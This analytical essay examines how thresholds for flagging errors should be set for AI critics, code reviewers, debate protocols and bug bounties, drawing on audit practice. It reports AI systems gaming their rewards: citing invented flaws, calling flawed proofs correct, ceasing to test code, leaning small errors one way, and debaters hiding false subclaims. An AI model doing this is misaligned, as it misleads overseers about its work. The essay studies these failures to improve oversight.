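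When the reward depended on the grade alone, the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by grading it correctly and citing problems that didn't exist, without finding the real error. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before.

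They similarly used rewards to make a proof-writing model admit its own mistakes. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave 76 percent of its weight to the proof and 24 percent to the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof could earn 0.24 if the model assessed it honestly, but nothing if the model called it perfect. After training, the model usually identified the genuine problems in proofs it couldn't complete. Improved skill at checking proofs may have contributed, since the training also taught this.

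In software review, the reward often depends on a reference list of problems. *Sphinx* (2026) trains a reviewer against a checklist derived from the code change, and reduces the reward if the review is too long compared with the reference. A model that reports a real but minor problem that isn't on the checklist gains nothing for it, and may lose some of the reward for the rest of its review.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that reviewers are less likely to catch minor errors. They found that the odds of detection were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for less severe ones, after adjusting for the size of the change, the type of bug and several other factors. They suggest that training and instructions direct the models towards serious problems. In *CR-Bench* (2026), all four reviewers tested also had the highest recall on severe defects and the lowest on minor ones.

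In Yang and colleagues' data, human reviewers did worse than AI reviewers on severe bugs and on reliability, and much better on code that would be hard to maintain, so people don't simply show the same preference for severe errors. The difference may reflect different incentives, since people who review a project's code often have to work with it later. Or the severe bugs may have been harder for people to see. The researchers chose their cases so that people had caught about half of the bugs before the code was added to the project. Adding the best model's findings to the human reviewers' would have raised the share of bugs caught to 82.1 percent.

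### When nobody acts on a flag

An error that an AI reviewer flags gets corrected only if someone acts on the flag. Zhang and colleagues studied 518,000 pull requests that were merged after an AI tool reviewed them. In more than half, no person commented or changed the code after the review. The researchers note that the developer may have found the review unhelpful or never read it. Several of them work for companies that sell or assess review tools, but their code and a sample of the data are public.

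Experts who judged 150 comments without knowing what the developer had done found that 60.7 percent identified real issues. Across 11 tools, developers tended to follow more suggestions from the tools whose comments the experts rated as more accurate. Developers' actions are therefore some evidence of quality, even though developers don't act on some valid comments.

Zhang and colleagues offer their data for both training and comparing reviewers. A critic rewarded only when a developer acted on its report would get no reward for reporting errors that developers habitually ignore, however harmful, and could learn to stop reporting them.

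Sometimes software discards an AI reviewer's findings before a person can see them. In *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall*, the company Kodus describes a case in which its reviewer raised ten findings and delivered none. The model that rated their severity had failed, so the system labelled every finding "medium" by default, and the delivery filter let through only "high". The user saw an empty review, which looked the same as a review of code with no errors.

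Ignoring minor flags can also be a sensible policy. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a model checks solutions to olympiad problems for critical errors and for major or minor gaps in the reasoning. Only critical errors and major gaps lead to rejection. Some of the gaps it reports are steps a mathematician would consider obvious. To catch serious errors that a single check might miss, the system runs the check five times and accepts a solution only if it passes every time.

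Flags also compete for the reader's attention. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews changed where the experts looked, and they found more low-severity problems than they did without the reviews, but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but seldom added their own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's but were no more complete.

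An AI system can be too quick to accept criticism of its answers. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions and then answer again after being challenged. The models' reward depends on both answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

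Suppose a model has one alternative to its first answer, and one of the two must be right. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the model should switch whenever the alternative seemed more likely. Under this reward, it should switch only if it is at least 59 percent sure that its first answer was wrong. It should therefore leave some likely errors in place, because the reward penalizes replacing a right answer much more heavily than keeping a wrong one.

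Xu and colleagues report that accuracy after the challenge was 51.5 percent for the smaller of two models trained this way, compared with 38.2 percent for the original model. Rewarding only the final answer gave little benefit. The challenges disagreed, asked for another check or expressed support, but contained no information about the question. The experiment therefore shows that training can stop a model from giving in to pressure, but not that the model would act on a flag that pointed out a real error.

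### Misses that a larger reward would not fix

Many errors survive because the reviewer can't recognize them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained critics to predict whether a coding agent's work would succeed. Critics trained only on standard test problems did no better than chance on real sessions with users. Given one successful piece of work and one unsuccessful one, they rated the successful one higher 45 to 48 percent of the time. Their training had rewarded them for recognizing failures of a different kind, so a higher reward for the same examples would not have helped.

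The information available to a critic matters as much as its training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when a bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowing the rest of the project or running the program. This effect was larger than that of severity. On private code from a large company, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Visibility explained only about a fifth of that gap, and the researchers suspect that the models also lacked specialist knowledge of the company's software.

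It is not always clear whether a reviewer missed an error because it lacked the skill or the incentive to find it. In *CR-Bench*, none of the four reviewers caught any memory errors, which developers usually find by running a program and watching what it does. A reviewer that can only read code can't be expected to catch these errors, but one that could run the code and seldom does may be saving effort.

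McAleese and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with competition problems. They gave contractors two programs, one that worked and one that didn't, and twenty minutes to choose between them without running either. Critiques from an early model did not help significantly. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to generate many programs to get one that worked, while the critic had a single attempt at each. They suspect the critiques didn't help because of this imbalance in computation. If so, the critic failed partly because it was given too little computation, but they did not test how much more it needed.

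## When do tolerated small errors add up to a large one?

A hundred errors of one unit each add up to about 10 units if their directions are random, because most of them cancel, and to 100 if they all point the same way. Even a slight bias outweighs the random scatter once there are enough errors. If 55 percent of the errors are upward, the bias and the scatter each contribute about 10 units to the total of a hundred errors. Over 10,000 errors, the scatter contributes about 100 units and the bias 1,000.

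Small chances of error can add up to a large one when every step has to be right. If failures are independent, a hundred steps that are each 99 percent reliable will all succeed only 37 percent of the time.

### Markets, forecasts and long tasks

Errors inside a market's fee band can largely cancel. Suppose a hundred unrelated Kalshi contracts are each worth 50 cents, and fees let each price sit anywhere from 48.25 to 51.75 cents. If every price in that range is equally likely, the sum of the prices will typically be off by about 10 cents on $50. Errors from tied-up money add up instead, because they all push prices near zero upwards. Contracts on a hundred unrelated events, each with a 1 percent chance and a year to run, could all trade at 4.8 cents. Those prices would imply that nearly five of the events will happen, when the average is one.

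When a forecaster stops researching early, her errors are mostly unrelated from one question to the next, so they shrink when her forecasts are averaged. A flaw in her method affects all her forecasts, so averaging doesn't shrink the error it causes. Multiplying forecasts is riskier than averaging them. If a project needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have, the project has a 35 percent chance of success. A forecaster who puts each chance at 92 percent implies a 43 percent chance of success.

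Long AI tasks most closely resemble the chain of steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a formula for how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can take 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time can take 693. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never repairs a mistake. To test whether reliability stays constant, they had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers a model saw, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

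Researchers disagree about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a 2026 study of AI agents, reports that the failure rate accelerates. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed a constant rate, then concluded from later data that it probably declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual evidence, a curve of success against task length, can't establish a decline. If half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half 10 percent, about 37 percent of ten-minute tasks fail. Doubling the length to twenty minutes cuts the success rate by only another quarter, so the risk appears to fall even though it stays constant within each kind of task.

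*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. In one test it describes, models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The 37 percent figure is therefore a reasonable first guess for a long task, though a slip does little harm in some tasks and leads to many more in others.

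### What a known threshold invites

Someone who knows which errors a checker ignores can make those errors in whichever direction helps them. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades. They look for material misstatements, those that would probably change the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb treats misstatements under 5 percent as immaterial. If a company earned $97 million and analysts expected $100 million, overstating profit by $3 million would meet the forecast and still count as immaterial.

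Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained in a speech that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). His staff responded with the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999). It opens with a company whose misstatements together raise profit by 4 percent, though no single item is off by more than 5 percent. The staff say that neither the company nor its auditor may treat the errors as immaterial just because they fall below 5 percent. They accept that threshold as a first step in the analysis, but say a smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or raises managers' pay.

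SAB 99 also tells companies to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together. They can't simply net one against another. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts mislead investors even when an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged. Errors from earlier years count too. A company that fails to write off another $1 million of worthless inventory each year overstates each year's profit by only $1 million, but after five years its balance sheet overstates its assets by $5 million.

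The staff accept that the law doesn't require major spending to fix small misstatements, though leaving one that would be cheap to fix is unlikely to be reasonable. This resembles a correction threshold, except that a deliberate misstatement can be unlawful even when it is immaterial.

### Do firms use the margin?

There is fairly good evidence that companies take advantage of auditors' tolerance for small errors. *Qualitative audit materiality and earnings management* found that companies that would otherwise have missed analysts' forecasts were more likely to lower their reported tax expense when the reduction fell below auditors' numerical thresholds. This alone doesn't prove that the thresholds mattered, because small gaps are easier to close by any method. But the practice became significantly less effective after SAB 99 and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened US financial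 reporting, as we would expect if companies had been relying on auditors to ignore small changes.

Libby and Kinney (2000), in *Does Mandated Audit Communication Reduce Opportunistic Corrections to Manage Earnings to Forecasts?*, asked audit managers what would happen after an auditor discovered a small overstatement. The managers thought a correction was less likely if it would make the company miss its forecast, even when the error could be measured objectively.

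British companies have to disclose their auditors' materiality thresholds, so researchers can compare companies with different thresholds directly. *Auditor Materiality Threshold and Audit Quality* finds that companies with lower thresholds were less likely to narrowly meet or beat forecasts. But auditors choose the thresholds, so other differences between their clients may explain part of this.

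Auditors also apply the 5 percent line less rigidly than the complaints suggest. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) examined the thresholds that US auditors used and found that they didn't simply follow the rule of thumb. A company that doesn't know the threshold has more trouble aiming just below it. But using judgment instead of a fixed number doesn't always make the standard stricter. In most of the correspondence with the SEC that Acito, Burks and Johnson reviewed in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a lot.

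### Training against a lenient critic

Training can lead an AI model to exploit a critic's threshold even if the model has no information about it. Training reinforces attempts that score higher, so if slightly wrong answers score better than right ones, the model will tend to produce more of the wrong ones.

Suppose a model forecasts a company's revenue by multiplying ten estimates, and a critic flags any estimate that is off by more than 5 percent. If every estimate is 4.9 percent off in a random direction, the forecast is typically off by about 16 percent. But if the people rating the forecasts slightly prefer optimistic ones, the model can raise its reward by making every estimate 4.9 percent too high, which makes the forecast 61 percent too high. If the model added the estimates instead, the total would be only 4.9 percent too high.

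A lenient critic lets small errors through, but something else has to make them lean in one direction, such as a rater's taste or a shortcut that saves computation. If nothing in the reward favours a small error over a correct answer, training puts no pressure on errors to go either way or to disappear.

Experiments support part of this argument. Models learn to exploit gaps in their reward, as Arbiter did when it largely stopped testing programs. Work that passes a check can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 30 percent of software patches that passed their tests behaved differently from the human-written version, but that finding doesn't show that training caused the differences or that they leaned in one direction. Neither result comes from an experiment that varied the size of error a critic ignored and measured what the model did below that threshold. The claim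 that models will systematically exploit such a margin is an inference from how training works and from what companies have done. It seems likely to hold wherever small errors are rewarded.

### Debate and stable arguments

In AI debate, two models argue about a question that is too hard for a person to judge directly. One breaks its claim into subclaims, and the debate moves to one of these and breaks it down further, until a person can judge what is left. A dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing an easy question into subclaims that include a false one neither debater can find. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime, even when finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim that the number is prime because no range contains a factor. Its opponent can't tell which range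 to challenge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent can express doubt without finding the flaw. One model, the prover, supplies the subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward that grows with the estimator's error. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't reliably find a bad estimate, so a false claim earns it little on average.

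The same freedom could let a dishonest estimator defeat a true claim. Suppose the claim needs all ten of its subclaims to hold, and they do. The estimator says the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. Its figures are consistent, but an error of 100 percentage points has become ten errors of 10 points. If each subclaim is split in the same way, the errors at the next level are one point each. The prover knows that the estimator is wrong but can point only to a tiny mistake.

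Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. They give a more stable example, an argument that most studies find a drug effective. If 400 of 600 studies do, a critic has to overturn 100 of them to erase the majority. If the critic picks those 100 at random, each of the 400 has only a one-in-four chance of being overturned, but the majority is always erased, so ρ is 4, as it would be if 4,000 of 6,000 studies found the drug effective.

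Stability limits how much the estimator can shrink an error from one level to the next. With a ρ of 4, an estimator that is wrong by 100 points about the main claim must either be wrong by at least 25 points about some subclaim or give estimates that contradict each other. The protocol also multiplies the reward per point by ρ at each level, so the estimator loses just as much reward for a smaller error further down.

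Without a stable argument, an honest prover can lose and the protocol may reject a true answer. The protocol still doesn't reward false answers, so this failure makes debate less useful but not less safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases a wider argument for trusting an AI system on this protocol, so it also assumes that a stable argument exists.

No one knows how many questions have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that enough independent pieces of evidence will make an argument stable, but that a judge must have some reason to believe they are independent. Beth Barnes, who described the problem of hidden flaws in 2020, commented that their definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The 2026 revision of the paper corrected a mistake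 in the definition. Such proofs now qualify, but with a ρ as large as the number of subclaims.

Stability also doesn't protect against mistakes that people share. Another commenter asked what would happen if judges always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving agreed that such a systematic bias could make the underlying reasoning unsafe before debate training began.

### Pooling small errors into one correction

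If one investigation can correct many errors, each can be smaller and still be worth correcting. With a $100 stake on each question under the quadratic rule and a $1 cost to investigate, a forecaster ignores errors of up to ten percentage points. If 25 forecasts share the same flaw and one $1 investigation can fix them all, she ignores only errors of up to two points. Correcting errors together saves nothing if each needs its own investigation, and it doesn't reduce a fee charged on every contract.

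A sponsor can also pool errors by asking one question about the whole project. The forecaster who said 92 percent instead of 90 at ten stages loses four cents on each, or 40 cents altogether. A single $100 question about whether the project will succeed costs her 73 cents. If her errors had cancelled, that question would have cost her almost nothing, which suits a sponsor who cares only about the overall result. An investor who reads the separate lines of a company's accounts needs the stricter treatment in SAB 99.

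Pooling is also the best way to find a consistent bias. When events have roughly even chances, it takes about 2,500 settled questions to detect a two-percentage-point bias with reasonable confidence. Somebody therefore has to record errors that aren't worth fixing on their own. Auditors already do this. According to THP's *What is audit materiality*, they normally list all misstatements except clearly trivial ones, and assess the uncorrected ones together at the end. Waiting until the end works for accounts, but it is too late for a long AI task that went wrong at step 30.

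### Random deep checks

The random checks that deter a worker from skipping steps can also deter small errors if the checks are thorough and the penalty is large enough. Suppose a model gains the equivalent of 10 cents from each small error that the ordinary critic ignores, and a deep check costs $50 and always finds the error. Deep-checking a random 1 percent of items costs an average of 50 cents per item, and any penalty above $10 outweighs the gain on average.

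The large penalties have drawbacks in training. The model meets one in only a hundredth of the cases, so it needs about a hundred times as many attempts to learn from the same number of penalties. False alarms matter more as well. If 1 percent of items contain an error and the deep check also condemns 2 percent of the correct ones, about two-thirds of the penalties punish good work. Penalties still can't deter unintended errors, but the checks do measure how common they are. (Planted errors can help to keep the deep checkers themselves alert.)

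Random checks are much less effective when the flaw is deep inside an argument. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a debate that follows random branches reaches a single false statement at the bottom once in 100,000 attempts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their protocol needs a number of debates proportional to ρ⁵, or roughly a thousand when ρ is 4, because the prover directs the search. If ρ is 10, the advantage disappears. The main burden is the estimator's computation, because the bound on it grows about eightfold with every extra subclaim per level.

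### Tighter thresholds where others build

Auditors use a stricter limit when searching for errors than when judging the finished accounts. The UK audit regulator, the FRC, explains in *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* that this lower limit, called performance materiality, allows for the risk that small errors add up. An auditor who could accept a total error of $5 million might plan the work as though the limit were $3.5 million.

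The limit has to be far stricter for a chain of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, using 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves. The system made separate model calls for each move, repeating them until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. The table applies their formula to a model that is right 99 percent of the time and has only one possible wrong answer.

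| Required lead in votes | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes only about four answers per move, so voting improves reliability with little computation. But it works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some step, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were badly formatted or otherwise suspicious, to reduce errors that several answers might share. Their puzzle has a known solution and divides neatly into tiny steps, unlike most work.

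In most projects, an overseer can save money by being strict only about the steps that matter most. If a mistake in one step also ruins nine later ones, it does ten times the damage, so the overseer can multiply the stake on that step by ten. The forecaster's threshold then falls from ten points to about three, and a checker will look for errors that are a tenth as common. An overseer can use stability in a similar way to decide how strict to be about an argument. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below 10 percent with three levels and a ρ of 4, each statement at the bottom must have less than a 0.16 percent chance of error. With a ρ of 10, that chance must be below 0.01 percent.

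Error rates measured on short tasks may be too low to use for setting these limits. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao gave the models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first ones in every experiment. This seems to be mostly because the longer version had longer lists to search. A step that passes its threshold when tested alone can therefore fail it as part of a longer task.

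## How should the threshold for flagging an error be set?

A critic is rarely certain that something is wrong. Reporting every suspicion would waste the overseer's time, but reporting only certainties would let real errors through. Somebody has to decide how likely an error must be before the critic reports it.

Suppose a right flag saves the overseer S, checking any flag costs her V, and a false alarm costs her a further F, perhaps because she changes something that was fine. If a flag has probability p of being right, its average value to her is

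p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

This is positive when

p > (V + F)/(S + F)

The right-hand side is the flagging threshold. The table gives it for three sets of costs.

| A right flag saves | V = $10, F = $20 | V = $10, F = 0 | V = $100, F = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 86% | 67% | never flag |
| $50 | 43% | 20% | never flag |
| $200 | 14% | 5% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 2.9% | 1% | 12% |
| $10,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

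When a check costs $10, an error worth less than that is never worth flagging, even if the critic is certain of it.

In 1970, C. K. Chow applied this reasoning in a rule for machines that classify patterns and may decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs $1 and passing the case to a person costs 10 cents, the machine should decline whenever its best guess is less than 90 percent likely to be right. Flagging an error is closer to the case studied in research on cost-sensitive classification, a yes-or-no decision in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Putting S, V and F into the formula from Charles Elkan's 2001 paper on the subject gives the threshold above.

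S is the amount the flag saves, which can be much less than the harm the error would do. If the overseer acts on only half of the correct flags, the threshold for a $200 error rises from 14 to 25 percent. If instead four out of five correct flags repeat something she already knows, it rises to 50 percent.

### OpenAI's choice

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off for OpenAI's code reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They want the expected benefit of each comment to exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, where a comment can be correct but not worth making.

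They chose to give up some recall for higher flag precision, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false flags, and it then catches nothing. They describe the balance as an opinionated guess, so they don't seem to have calculated it from measurements of the harm done by missed errors and false flags.

Authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change, compared with 53 percent of comments on code written by people. These figures are a rough guide to flag precision, since authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. If the comments they acted on were the correct ones, and V and F are $10 and $20, the comments pay for themselves when a correct one saves more than about $37 on average.

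The average of 52.7 percent across all the reviewer's comments still doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because the threshold concerns the least certain comment the reviewer makes. A critic whose confidence was spread evenly between 14 and 100 percent would be right 57 percent of the time, even though some of its flags had only a 14 percent chance of being right.

Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation the reviewer could use on problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of the severe problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. They say that extra computation mostly improved its calibration (how well its confidence matched how often it was right) and reduced false alarms. That would make any threshold work better, because the rule depends on how accurately the critic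 estimates p. But the test contained only known problems, so it can't show whether the extra computation also produced correct new findings.

Other changes improved both the precision and recall of flags. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. An overseer who can give a critic better information should probably do that before adjusting the threshold.

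### Why a critic should flag more in training

When training a model to write code, by contrast, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible and accept an over-sensitive checker. The formula also gives a low threshold in this case. No person reads the flags, so V is close to zero, and a false alarm only gives one of many attempts a slightly wrong reward. If V is zero, F is $1 and a correct flag saves $20, the threshold is about 5 percent.

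A checker used in training can also have extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code is supposed to do. A deployed checker has to infer what the developer intended, often from incomplete specifications, and the developer has to read whatever it writes.

F isn't zero in training, though, because a checker that consistently flags a harmless style teaches the model to avoid it. False alarms that fall at random largely cancel over many attempts. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy a checker may become overly cautious or write in a stylized way. They therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task, although the same model both writes and reviews the code. A strict checker also gives some protection against the small errors in one direction that a lenient one can encourage.

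### Cloudflare's choice, and what outsiders have measured

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, also chose to limit what its AI code reviewer reports. It first gave a language model the changed code and asked it to find bugs, but the model returned many vague suggestions and nonexistent errors. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialized reviewers pass their findings to a coordinator, which removes duplicates, nitpicks and speculation and checks uncertain findings against the source code.

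Each reviewer has a list of things to ignore. The security reviewer must leave out risks that need unlikely conditions, suggestions for extra defences where the main ones are adequate, and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. A critical finding blocks the change, but a single warning in otherwise clean code doesn't.

How thoroughly a change is searched for errors depends on how much harm an error there could do. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets two agents and costs 20 cents to review on average, while a large change gets at least seven agents and costs $1.68. Any change to security-sensitive files gets the full review, however short it is.

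In 30 days in March and April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews at an average cost of $1.19 and reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Each finding therefore cost roughly a dollar of computation, the same as 36 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If reading and checking a finding takes several minutes, V is much larger than the cost of producing it.

Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were right or led to a change. Its main evidence of success is that engineers used an emergency override on only 0.6 percent of changes. This could mean that the reviewer seldom blocked good code, or that rewriting the code was easier than asking for an override. The severity labels are also hard to judge, because Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4 percent, but its own counts give the code quality reviewer 8.6 percent.

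Few outsiders have measured reviewers like these. The expert ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study come closest. OpenHands, which makes coding agents, measured its own reviewer over six months. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith report that the rate at which developers adopted its suggestions is approaching the rate for human reviewers. However, they count a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a reviewer that never made a suggestion would score 100 percent.

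*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested critics of scientific papers more independently, by building a benchmark of errors in economic policy research. The first reasoning models caught about 30 percent of the errors, and in July 2026 one model reached 99 percent on papers with a single error. The lowest price of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. The paper measured flag precision on an earlier model, so there is no matching false-alarm rate for the 99 percent result. Even so, when a critic can find nearly every error, those that remain are mostly ones it doesn't report or that nobody acts on.

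### What happened when reporting became cheap

So far the overseer has chosen the threshold, but a critic that is rewarded for its flags has its own. If it costs a reporter c to file a report and she receives R when the overseer accepts it, she files when p exceeds c/R. V and F don't affect her decision because somebody else bears them.

Bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find security flaws, show what this can lead to. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) published fixed prices for its public program. The table compares the private threshold of someone who spends $50 worth of effort on a report with that of someone whose AI model writes it for $1.

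| Severity | Reward | Threshold if filing costs $50 | Threshold if filing costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Medium | $2,000 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| High | $5,000 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Critical | $10,000 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Paying more for reports of more serious flaws moves the threshold in the right direction, because a serious flaw is worth reporting with less certainty. But much of what kept people from filing doubtful reports was the work of writing them, and AI has removed that work.

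The open-source project curl makes software for transferring data over the internet, which runs in as many as 30 billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The project paid from $500 for a report of a minor security flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg told an audience "that's why every report is labeled critical". Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports Stenberg's estimate that one report in six used to identify a real security flaw, and that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. One report included a function that didn't exist and a faked debugging session.

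If a report takes three hours to assess at $100 an hour, finding each real flaw costs $1,800 when one report in six is real and $7,500 when one in 25 is. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

The junk then largely disappeared. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15 to 16 percent were confirmed as real flaws. The drop in junk fits the idea that the money had attracted careless reports, but the AI models had also improved, and the project had changed how it received reports. A few days after the bounty ended, Stenberg's impression was that ending it might not make much difference.

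Other programs have closed or tightened their rules. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because, it said, the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Apple can pause a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated submissions of untested AI findings, and can remove anyone paused more than twice, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. GitHub now gives newcomers up to four submissions to prove themselves.

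Under these rules, reporters share the consequences of a false alarm, because a bad report puts their future rewards at risk. A cap on the number of reports is cruder, since it can also block valid ones.

GitHub's public program pays forty times as much for a critical finding as for a low-severity one, but a researcher can qualify for its better-paid private program with either one critical finding or seven low-severity ones. This entry rule may partly offset the difference in pay, because it gives researchers who want to join an extra reason to collect minor flaws.

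### When the flags are true but not worth having

Demanding stronger proof doesn't help an overseer whose problem is reports that are true but have little value. In November 2026, Anthropic's vulnerability scanner sent curl 45 reports of security flaws, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
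| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Flag precision is 91 percent if any real problem counts as a correct flag, and 11 percent if only security flaws count. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities. The 11 percent figure is low partly because curl raised its bar for minor flaws.

Repeated reports cause the same difficulty. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, and has traditionally credited $2.56 to the first person to find each one (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had posted updated lists of known errors. AI had made his readers so productive that he could no longer keep up, and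 a random sample suggested that the vast majority of recent reports were repeats. Rewarding only the first finder doesn't prevent repeats when a report takes almost no effort to send and nobody can see what others have sent.

Knuth insists on checking every report himself, so he is limited by time rather than money. For an overseer in that position, V includes the value of whatever she would otherwise have checked. If checking one flag means skipping another worth $150, the threshold for a $200 error rises from 14 to 77 percent, ignoring the $10. A threshold that suits ten reports a week can therefore be much too low for ten a day, about the rate Stenberg describes in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026.

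### Paying for harm avoided

The overseer can make the critic's private threshold match her own by having it share her gains and losses from each flag. The critic should earn S − V for a correct flag and lose V + F for a false one. Its average reward for a flag then equals the flag's average value to her, so it flags when she would want it to. With V at $10 and F at $20, the payments are as follows.

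| Error is worth | Right flag earns | False flag costs | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$5 | $30 | never flag |
| $15 | $5 | $30 | 86% |
| $50 | $40 | $30 | 43% |
| $200 | $190 | $30 | 14% |
| $10,000 | $9,990 | $30 | 0.3% |

The penalty for a false flag is the same in every row, so the overseer only has to put a value on errors she has confirmed. A critic gains nothing by labelling everything critical, because its label doesn't affect its reward.

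By contrast, a critic that earns one point for each right flag and loses one for each false flag reports any error it thinks is more likely real than not. It would ignore a $200 error with a 40 percent chance of being real, though flagging it would have been worth $58 to the overseer, and report a $15 error with a 60 percent chance of being real, which would cost her $9. No single penalty for false flags fixes both mistakes, because the right threshold depends on the size of the error.

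Halving all the payments leaves the flagging threshold unchanged, as long as filing a flag costs the critic nothing. But it weakens the incentive to look for errors, and roughly doubles the error rate below which a critic stops looking. An overseer who pays human reporters has to weigh this weaker incentive against her budget. In training, the reward is only a number, so she can keep it at the full amount.

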